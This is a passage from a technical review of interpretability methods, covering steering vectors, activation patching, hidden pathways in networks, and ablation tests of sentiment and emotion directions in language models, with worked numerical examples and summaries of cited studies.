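Directions may also disagree because steering and fine-tuning can make different changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two for small edits to a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Such a block first multiplies the hidden state x by a weight matrix W. Steering adds Wδ to the result, where δ is the change to the state, and fine-tuning adds (ΔW)x, where ΔW is the change to the weights. The edits match at this step if

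Wδ = (ΔW)x.

The right-hand side depends on x, so the matching δ usually does too. A fixed steering vector can therefore match fine-tuning on one state but not on another. This may partly explain why learned strengths did much better than fixed ones in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. A LoRA update with one output direction also adds that direction in an amount that depends on the input.

Adila and colleagues let steering depend on the input and find that it still differs from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a block changes only what the block adds to the residual stream, while steering after that addition changes the whole sum.

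In a one-dimensional version of their example, the block computes max(x, 0) and the layer adds the result to x, so −1 stays −1 and 1 becomes 2. Fine-tuning can rescale what the block adds, which could change the second output from 2 to 5, but the first stays at −1 because the block adds nothing there. Steering that multiplies the sum keeps the two outputs in the same ratio, as in −3 and 6. Steering that adds a fixed amount keeps them 3 apart, as in 2 and 5. None of these edits alone can produce −3 and 5, but fine-tuning and multiplication together can.

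If a task needs the outputs −3 and 5, the two methods will fail in different ways and may learn different directions as they approximate it. Their disagreement reflects the limits of each edit and is not evidence about which directions the original model uses. The training setup can also affect which directions the methods learn. When Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of edit at once with the same objective, the two at first learned overlapping subspaces.

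### What agreement and disagreement prove

Two steering vectors that both work can have a cosine near zero and still work through the same quantity. The low cosine shows only that the vectors differ and that neither is the only one that works. Suppose u is the direction the model uses for sentiment, and two steering vectors each lie 80 degrees from it, with their remaining components orthogonal to each other. Each has a cosine of 0.17 with u, so their cosine with each other is 0.17², or 0.03, the same size as in the film-review task. Yet adding 29 units of either vector moves a review's activation 5 units along u. Testing whether a shared component like this is responsible would require removing it from both vectors and steering again.

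High cosines also need careful interpretation. A cosine of 0.5 means that a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, while the remaining three-quarters is orthogonal to it. Even if two vectors are identical, both could lie along a dormant direction.

If a student learns from text that a steered model wrote, agreement is expected for any vector that affects the text, so it is weak evidence. A more informative test would be to fine-tune an unsteered model on film reviews written by people and measure how far its hidden states shift along a sentiment vector computed beforehand. Measuring the shift along a random vector of the same length would show how much to expect by chance.

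Even a large shift would be evidence only about the fine-tuned model, which may not use the same directions as the original. In Blank and colleagues' work, training itself displaced the students' hidden states along random vectors. To find out whether the original model used the sentiment vector, we have to test that model with its weights unchanged.

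## Tests for pathways the model does not normally use

Activation patching is one way to test an unchanged model. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace some of its activations with values recorded on another prompt, and see how the output changes. The size of the edit comes from natural runs, whereas in ordinary steering the experimenter chooses it.

Patching can also be limited to a single direction. If x is the state to edit, y is the state from the other prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

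x + (y·v − x·v)v.

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch along v can produce the expected answer even if v is not a direction the model uses, although neither a dormant nor a disconnected direction would produce that answer alone. If v is dormant, x and y have about the same component along it, so the patch changes almost nothing. If v is disconnected, the patch changes the state but not the output.

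### Half disconnected, half dormant

Let n be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one at right angles to it, both of length 1, and let v = (n + m)/√2. The states x and y differ along n but not along m, so

y·v − x·v = (y·n − x·n)/√2,

and the patch adds

½(y·n − x·n)(n + m).

The part along n does not affect later layers, but the part along m, ½(y·n − x·n)m, does. The disconnected direction n provides the difference between the prompts, and the dormant direction m turns that difference into a change in the output. Patching along either direction alone would have no effect on the output.

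The small network described earlier copies its input to units 1 and 3, keeps unit 2 at zero, and outputs the sum of the three units, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Inputs of 1 and 5 give hidden states of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and outputs of 1 and 5. Patching unit 3 from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 changes the hidden state to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5.

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives an output of 5. The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), which gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But unit 3, which normally carries the input to the output, still has its old value of 1. The whole change in output came through unit 2, which is zero for every natural input.

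### An example in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of task as the earlier Anne and Tom example. Each sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and stops after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

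They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces a desired answer. They trained one direction on the 3,072 activations inside that feed-forward block and another on the 768 entries of the residual stream after layer 8. In each case, they patched in values from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order to try to make the model answer "John".

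The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. At 0% the difference is unchanged, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
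| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, the patch depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself. Replacing all the block's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, so the block's normal response to the reordered names wasn't making the model favour "John". The researchers also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a direction like this can exist even if the block has learned nothing about names.

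In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction separated the two name orders well, and removing its disconnected part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names. This is unusually complete evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because it covers both how activations naturally vary along it and which components read it.

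The block's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. "Disconnected" has a looser meaning in the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that all later components ignored. They instead removed whatever three important attention heads ignored, so they had to know which heads mattered.

They still recommend the residual stream for such searches because everything the model computes at a token passes through it, whereas information can bypass a single feed-forward block.

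### The dispute over "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural inputs generally cause some variation in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They see a direction's dependence on this part as an interesting fact about the network's geometry.

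Wu and colleagues support this with the small network. Changes along (1, 0, 0) don't affect its output, and neither do changes along (0, −1, 2), because unit 2 has twice the weight of unit 3. Unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect. The test would then reject the one direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

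That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Patching along the rescaled vector gives the full output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. Patching along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. Because the network has only one output, removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), which includes unit 3. The test doesn't wrongly reject unit 3, but it can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2's block, which has 768 outputs.

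Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall sharply without changing the answer. It halves, for example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by noting that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. On a typical prompt, reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would make the right name about 6.5 times as likely as the wrong one, down from about 33 times.

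A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is weaker. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, many directions could produce one chosen answer but might not work for any other fact.

A deeper disagreement is whether two parts of the block might both represent name order and cancel each other. In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. One could say that both directions carry the input and their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the network's hidden coordinates can make the misleading direction play the role of unit 3. They find cancellation implausible in GPT-2 because it would have to happen in nearly every feed-forward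 block between two communicating components, and because patching also works with random weights.

For steering, what the feed-forward block does in natural runs matters more than whether the effect is called an "illusion". Wu and colleagues' own search produced closely matching results on that point. Patches in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patches in the feed-forward block.

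### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues extend the problem from directions to any part of a network. They define a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive for natural states in a given context, but that an intervention can activate so that it influences behaviour. They call a departure from natural states "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that undermines the claim being made. A departure that has no effect on later layers is harmless for many purposes.

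Their main example is an ordinary difference in means, added at full strength. Four numbers feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

- Unit 1: 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: x₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

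| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class-B states into class A. It moves the first entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states, and the second through unit 1, which is also active for a natural class-A state. The same vector can therefore work through a hidden pathway for one input and a normal pathway for another.

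The two classes are perfectly separated along this vector, so it isn't dormant. The vector activates the hidden pathway because it changes several numbers together in a way that no natural input does. So even if natural activations vary along a steering vector, the vector may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

For the first class-B state, unit 3 switches on when the steering strength exceeds two-thirds of the full vector, unit 2 when it exceeds the full vector, and unit 1 when it exceeds twice the full vector. At exactly two-thirds, the state has the same position along the vector as the natural class-A states, but its score is still zero. No strength can move this state into class A without unit 3.

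Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. In this example, unit 3 then switches off and the score returns to zero. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A states, which itself scores zero. A state that reached this average without activating unit 3 would therefore also fail the check.

A hidden pathway can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value can push the output towards a third class, C. The steered state gives class A when that value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. Natural states switch to C only above 1.25. An experiment that kept the context value below 0.75 would miss the difference.

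As with dormant directions, whether this does harm depends on what researchers want the intervention to prove.

### Planting pathways in pretrained models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted some in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

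Each modified model had 24 extra units. A unit became active only if the state extended further along a chosen direction than it ever did on the task's prompts. The units were therefore inactive in natural runs and did not change the model's answers. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the units off to see whether the intended answer disappeared.

In the first of four versions, the extra units wrote directly towards certain words. In the second, they drove one existing feed-forward unit, and in the third they drove 64, often beyond the 
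normal range. In the hardest version, they drove 128 existing units but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural states could identify interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural states had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so successes through planted pathways were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while the normal route often needs a larger one.

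The design favours this result, because the pathways' thresholds lay just outside the natural range and a small further push had a large effect. Still, the result shows that later layers can process a steered state abnormally even when it is close to natural states.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention:

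1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward unit, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Perform the intervention and note the answer and its margin, the difference between the two answers' logits.
3. Repeat the intervention while holding every later unit within its range for natural runs with that answer. Work forward layer by layer, so that each layer receives the restricted outputs of earlier ones.
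4. Divide the margin lost by the median margin in natural runs. If the margin grows instead, the score is zero.

Suppose natural answers typically win by a margin of 4, and an intervention makes "she" beat "he" by 5. If "he" wins by 1 when the later units are restricted, the margin for "she" has fallen by 6, and the intervention's HPC is 6/4, or 1.5. If restricting the units changes nothing, HPC is 0.

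This method worked well when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their ranges. Among successful interventions, it identified those that depended on a planted pathway with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00. The version with new units is an easy case because restricting a normally silent unit to zero switches it off.

HPC was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range. On the three larger models, its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations before applying the limits raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task it was still 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

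### When optimisation finds the hidden route

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions in models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of successful patches got most of their margin from the planted pathways, depending on the model and which of the three more visible versions was used. These figures are averages over settings. DAS rewards the right answer regardless of which pathway produces it, so training found directions that used the easier pathway.

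The share depended heavily on the task and the pathway. For choosing "is" or "are", it was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, where the normal signal was strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen. On the pronoun task, it was 6% to 25% when every driven unit stayed within its range. The researchers also chose how strong to make the planted pathways, so these percentages don't estimate how often optimisation finds hidden pathways in ordinary models.

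Liu and Chen added a penalty to the training objective for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, though the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred DAS from the main natural directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still ran mainly through planted pathways, so the penalty works only if the search can reach a natural route.

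In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions using ordinary DAS, whole-state patching or differences in means had an HPC above 1. For differences in means, the share was zero in nine of the eleven model-task combinations and at most 0.2% in the other two. These tests included the task with repeated names.

Qwen was the exception. When DAS could not use the main natural direction or the one it had found before, about 32% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task had an HPC above 1. Such searches are likely to produce false positives, but Liu and Chen could not confirm that these were false because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

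The low figures are good evidence only against hidden pathways that push single units outside their ranges. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on those pathways when single units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when the units stayed within range. The method also restricts only feed-forward units at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or other tokens.

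### Comparing a part with the whole state

Whole-state patching is another check, and it requires no knowledge of the pathway. An experimenter replaces the entire hidden state at one place in the network with the state from another prompt. The method uses no training, so the result shows how much of the difference between the prompts the network itself passes on through that place.

One might expect a single direction to have a smaller effect than the whole state, but learned directions often have a larger one. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. Let Δ be the natural difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small push in each direction. To first order, meaning that the output responds linearly, whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d changes it by

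(w·d)(d·Δ).

Summing this quantity over a full set of orthogonal directions gives w·Δ, so the parts' effects on the output add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching because it also moves the state 0.354 units along the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the two prompts. Patching along the direction at right angles moves the state by the same amount the opposite way along that coordinate. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the halfway direction captures the concept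 better.

If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. As in the mixture that Makelov and colleagues described, this direction combines the first coordinate, which varies but has no effect, with the second, which could have an effect but doesn't vary.

When all pairs of prompts share the same gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average natural difference, the largest effect for a single direction, relative to the whole, is

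½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 45 degrees this is 1.207, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, *Whose Effect Is It?* found a median angle of 79.7 degrees in the last state before the output. At that angle, one direction can have 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

### Changing the objective

*Whose Effect Is It?* tested whether training produces this excess by training DAS with different objectives in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, the median effect in the last state was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with an objective that penalised any difference from the whole-state effect gave a median result 3.0% away from it.

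This shows that the same network allows both results, and that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on what training rewards. It isn't evidence that the second set of directions is more faithful, because an objective aimed at the whole-state effect should end up near it.

Earlier in the network, *Whose Effect Is It?* compared cross-entropy DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of task, sentence region and layer in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. Again, training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each combination removed most of the excess.

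Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the edited token, even when the natural difference between the prompts wouldn't. Holding all later attention patterns at their original values removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

### A check for reported effects

*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends reporting any learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same place:

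1. Measure the whole-state effect, both alone and when patched together with one other region of the same layer. Use the larger contribution, since some regions matter only in combination.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the way the direction was chosen.
3. If the whole state has no clear effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

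In each case, repeat the learned patch with later attention patterns held fixed.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on reviews like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each number is an average over 100 pairs of reviews, given as a fraction of the effect of swapping the whole review for one of the opposite sentiment.

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
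|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The whole layer 10 state at "cherished" contributes only about a tenth of the sentiment, but the learned direction makes that one word appear to carry most of it. Nearly all of this excess passes through attention. The excess in the last state does not involve attention, because the model computes its answer directly from that state.

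The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't show how they are produced. In the small network, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway.

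### Applying the tests to additive steering

Patching along a dormant direction alone does nothing, because natural states do not differ along it. Additive steering lacks this safeguard, because the experimenter chooses the strength. The table shows how each kind of edit changes the small network's output.

| Direction | Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Add 2 units to any state |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (disconnected) | 0 | 0 |
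| Unit 2 (dormant) | 0 | +4 |
| Unit 3 (used) | +4 | +2 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | +4 | +2.8 |

Patching along a vector can separate unit 2 from unit 3, which adding the vector can't do. To test a sentiment vector s, one would take a harsh review and a kind one that are otherwise alike, and replace only the harsh review's activation component along s with the kind review's. If adding s changes the model's verdict but this patch doesn't, s may be dormant, or the natural difference along s may be too small to change the verdict alone. Comparing logits rather than final answers would help detect small effects.

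If the patch works, s could still combine disconnected and dormant parts. To check, researchers would remove the disconnected part and patch again. Removing it from an additive edit would be uninformative, because the disconnected part never affected the output. For example, adding either (2, 2, 0) or (0, 2, 0) to the small network raises its output by 4. In the residual stream, isolating the disconnected part also requires knowing which later components read the concept, which researchers often don't know for traits such as politeness.

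HPC needs less adaptation for steering, because one can restrict later units in a steered run just as in a patched one. Liu and Chen's difference-in-means tests already used additive steering, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the natural difference. But a hidden unit may switch on only above some strength, as in Grant and colleagues' example, so a result at one strength may not hold at a higher one.

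Liu and Chen's results show how much the step size matters. They trained DAS directions in unmodified models, so training couldn't have aimed the directions at pathways planted later. They then used the directions in models with planted pathways and multiplied each patch by up to 4. On the pronoun task, the more visible pathways supplied most of the margin in 31% to 63% of successes in the three larger models.

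HPC has another gap when someone steers at the final token. The added vector stays in the residual stream until the output, so it can raise the logit for "great" without passing through a feed-forward unit. Restricting those units would not remove this effect, even if the vector were dormant.

A steering vector can be compared meaningfully with whole-state patching only at a stated strength α, because many vectors can exceed the whole-state effect if α is large enough. For a difference in means, the natural choice is its original length, which moves the mean activation for harsh reviews to the mean for kind ones. If later layers respond linearly and in the same way to every review, adding the vector at this length has the same average effect as whole-state patching. An effect several times larger would need another explanation.

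### Why optimised vectors may differ from differences in means

If two groups of states have the same average along a dormant direction, their difference in means has no component along it, apart from sampling noise. That difference may still include disconnected parts and can activate a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues' example shows.

Training a vector for its effect does not provide this protection. If the response is linear and the vector's length is fixed, the most effective vector points along the gradient w, regardless of the natural difference Δ. In the small network, w is (0, 2, 1). Adding 0.8w raises the output by 4, of which 3.2 comes through the dormant unit 2. Adding the difference in means between inputs 1 and 5, which is (4, 0, 4), also raises the output by 4, but entirely through unit 3.

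DAS differs from this because a patch can only transfer differences that occur naturally. Its strongest direction is therefore a compromise between Δ and w. An optimised additive vector does not depend on natural variation unless the training objective includes it. This may be one reason why the reasoning vectors that Cai and colleagues trained lay mostly outside the directions of greatest natural variance, though a model can also use directions with little natural variance.

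Measurements in *Whose Effect Is It?* fit this account. Across all the places tested except those for the repeated-name task, patching along the difference in means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them, which was not trained, had 2.11 times the effect. The excess over whole-state patching therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training produces it by favouring such directions.

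## When a steering vector can be called a feature of the model

Calling a steering vector "the model's sentiment feature" can mean any of three things. The first is that adding the vector changes the sentiment of the model's output. The second is that, in ordinary text, hidden states lie further along the vector when the text is more positive. The third is that the model's classification of a review depends partly on where the hidden state lies along the vector.

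Steering a model successfully by adding a vector supports only the claim that the vector can control the model's behaviour. Showing that the vector also tracks the concept requires measurements on natural text that played no part in finding it. To show that the model uses the vector, an experiment must change the values the model itself produces along it and find that the model's ordinary behaviour gets worse.

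### Control, tracking and use come apart

Steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the direction is dormant, meaning that the model doesn't normally activate it. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, though researchers sometimes infer this. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, relies on steering to prove that a model "uses" a direction.

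In a case study, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a "control handle", meaning a vector that reliably shifts behaviour, from a claim such as "the model represents honesty", which is about a variable inside the model that mediates its computation. A vector can shift behaviour without corresponding to such a variable because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, it may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature. For example, pushing towards the word "terrible" just before the output makes that word more likely without any assessment of the film being reviewed.

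Some directions track a concept but don't control it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the hidden states but whose directions have no effect when added, because the direction that separates the examples doesn't line up with the relevant output words. In Gemma-2-2B, steering on one family of concepts had an efficiency score of 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13. Layer 24 is close to the output, so adding a vector there can make the right words more likely almost directly. Steering works well at that layer for this reason, but its success there is poor evidence of what the model uses.

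The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for changing it. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that a difference in means suppressed tool use in Llama-3.1-70B far more than a probe's direction did. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found the opposite for communicative intent, such as whether someone wants to vent or get a solution. A classifier's direction steered the model and the difference in means did not, but the classifier's direction worked at a later layer, which could explain the result.

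A model can be built around its concept directions. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learns one vector per concept as a parameter and uses it to form predictions, so steering injects a vector the model already relies on. With an ordinary model, researchers have to test by experiment whether the model relies on the steering vector.

### Removing the sentiment direction

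In a removal test, or ablation, researchers take the direction out of natural runs and see whether behaviour gets worse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence that it is necessary. Removing a dormant direction should have no effect, because natural states don't vary along it.

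Tigges and colleagues ran this test on sentences from real film reviews. They appended "Review Sentiment:" to each one and compared the probabilities that Pythia-2.8B gave to "positive" and "negative". They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

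Removing the direction only at the commas lowered performance by 18 points. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with an average comma state lowered it by 19, which suggests that most of the commas' contribution to the classification lay along this direction. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied the information there from nearby words and used it later, which steering experiments wouldn't have revealed.

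One weakness is that the direction came from DAS, which can find mixtures of a disconnected part and a dormant part that pass a removal test. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, an input a gives the hidden state (a, 0, a) and the output a. Removing the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state to (a/2, −a/2, a), and the output becomes 2 × (−a/2) + a = 0. Removing unit 3, which carries the input to the output, also gives 0. The misleading direction passes because removing it pushes unit 2 to a value it never has in natural runs. If we hold unit 2 at zero during the removal, the output stays at a.

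A difference in means largely avoids this problem. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means and the DAS direction had a cosine of 0.87, which is an angle of about 30 degrees. The two are clearly related but not identical, and the removal experiment used only the DAS direction.

### Repeating the removal test

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, partly repeated the result with a direction found without sentiment labels. Radwan averaged a model's hidden states over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages were most spread out. Removing this direction everywhere lowered accuracy on film reviews from 88% to 82% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84% to 69% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 88% to 50% in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

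These accuracies measure a separate classifier that Radwan trained on the unaltered hidden states, not the models' own answers. If that classifier relies on the removed component, its accuracy will fall even if the model never uses the component. We'd also expect accuracy to fall to 50% if the removal shifted every review to the same side of the classifier's threshold. The fall is therefore evidence more about whether the component tracks the concept than about whether the model uses it. Adding the same axis steered Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models, although the largest removal effect was in a Qwen model.

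In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured the models' own answers. They removed a seven-dimensional space, spanned by directions for eight emotions, from two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. This space contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of a difference-in-means sentiment vector. Removing it at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

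However, the random spaces contained much less of each hidden state. Removing the emotion space changed 4.7% of the state's squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, whereas removing a random space changed 0.8% and 0.4%. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled the emotion removal down to match the size of the random one. The extra loss from removing emotion directions then fell to 2.4 and 1.1 points on tweets. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

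Matching the edits by size makes the comparison fairer but the test weaker. The size of the edit grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the random edits meant removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. A better test would remove the whole component and use a control edit of the same size, such as one along directions in which natural states vary for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The random control that Tigges and colleagues used has the same size problem, though the mismatch is much less likely to explain all of a 38-point loss.

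### When removal misleads

A model can use a direction and still perform well when that direction is removed. Suppose two directions both encode whether a review is positive or negative, and later layers use whichever value is larger. Removing either one changes nothing. Networks can also compensate when a component fails, which researchers call self-repair. Tigges and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why their interventions didn't account for all of the model's performance.

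A model has other information it could use when a direction is removed. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. A single sentiment direction computed from some of the events closely matched the average positive–negative difference on new events, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between one positive text and its negative twin. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. If later layers can use that remainder to recover whether a text is positive or negative, removing the shared direction will understate how much the model normally relies on it.

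Removing a direction can also do damage unrelated to the concept. If all reviews lie far from zero along the direction, projecting it out moves every state a long way and may ruin the answer, even if no information about sentiment is lost. Setting the component to its average avoids this. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that ablation at the last layer can have too little effect or make the model's output collapse. The direction that best separated the paper's examples was also the least effective one to ablate, so a direction that tracks a concept well won't necessarily have a large effect when removed.

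### Reading a trait before the model answers

If a vector tracks something relevant to behaviour, its value before the model answers should help predict the answer. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be tested this way. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes how contrasting answers that express a trait with neutral ones produces a persona vector, and how adding that vector changes the model's behaviour. Projecting unsteered hidden states onto the same vector gives a reading of the trait.

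*Neural Transparency* (2025) compared such readings with participants' predictions of how strongly their own system prompts would bring out various traits in a chatbot. For empathy, the predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the persona vector's activation. That is decent agreement, but it doesn't measure how well the activation matched what the chatbot went on to write.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who felt them. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings. In separate prompts that asked how the model would feel about each activity, they measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words naming the activity, before the model answered. The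 activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

Each reading accounts for about half of the variation in preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues chose these two examples from a large set of vectors, so the correlations would probably be somewhat lower for new activities. An activity's content could also raise both the reading and the preference without one affecting the other.

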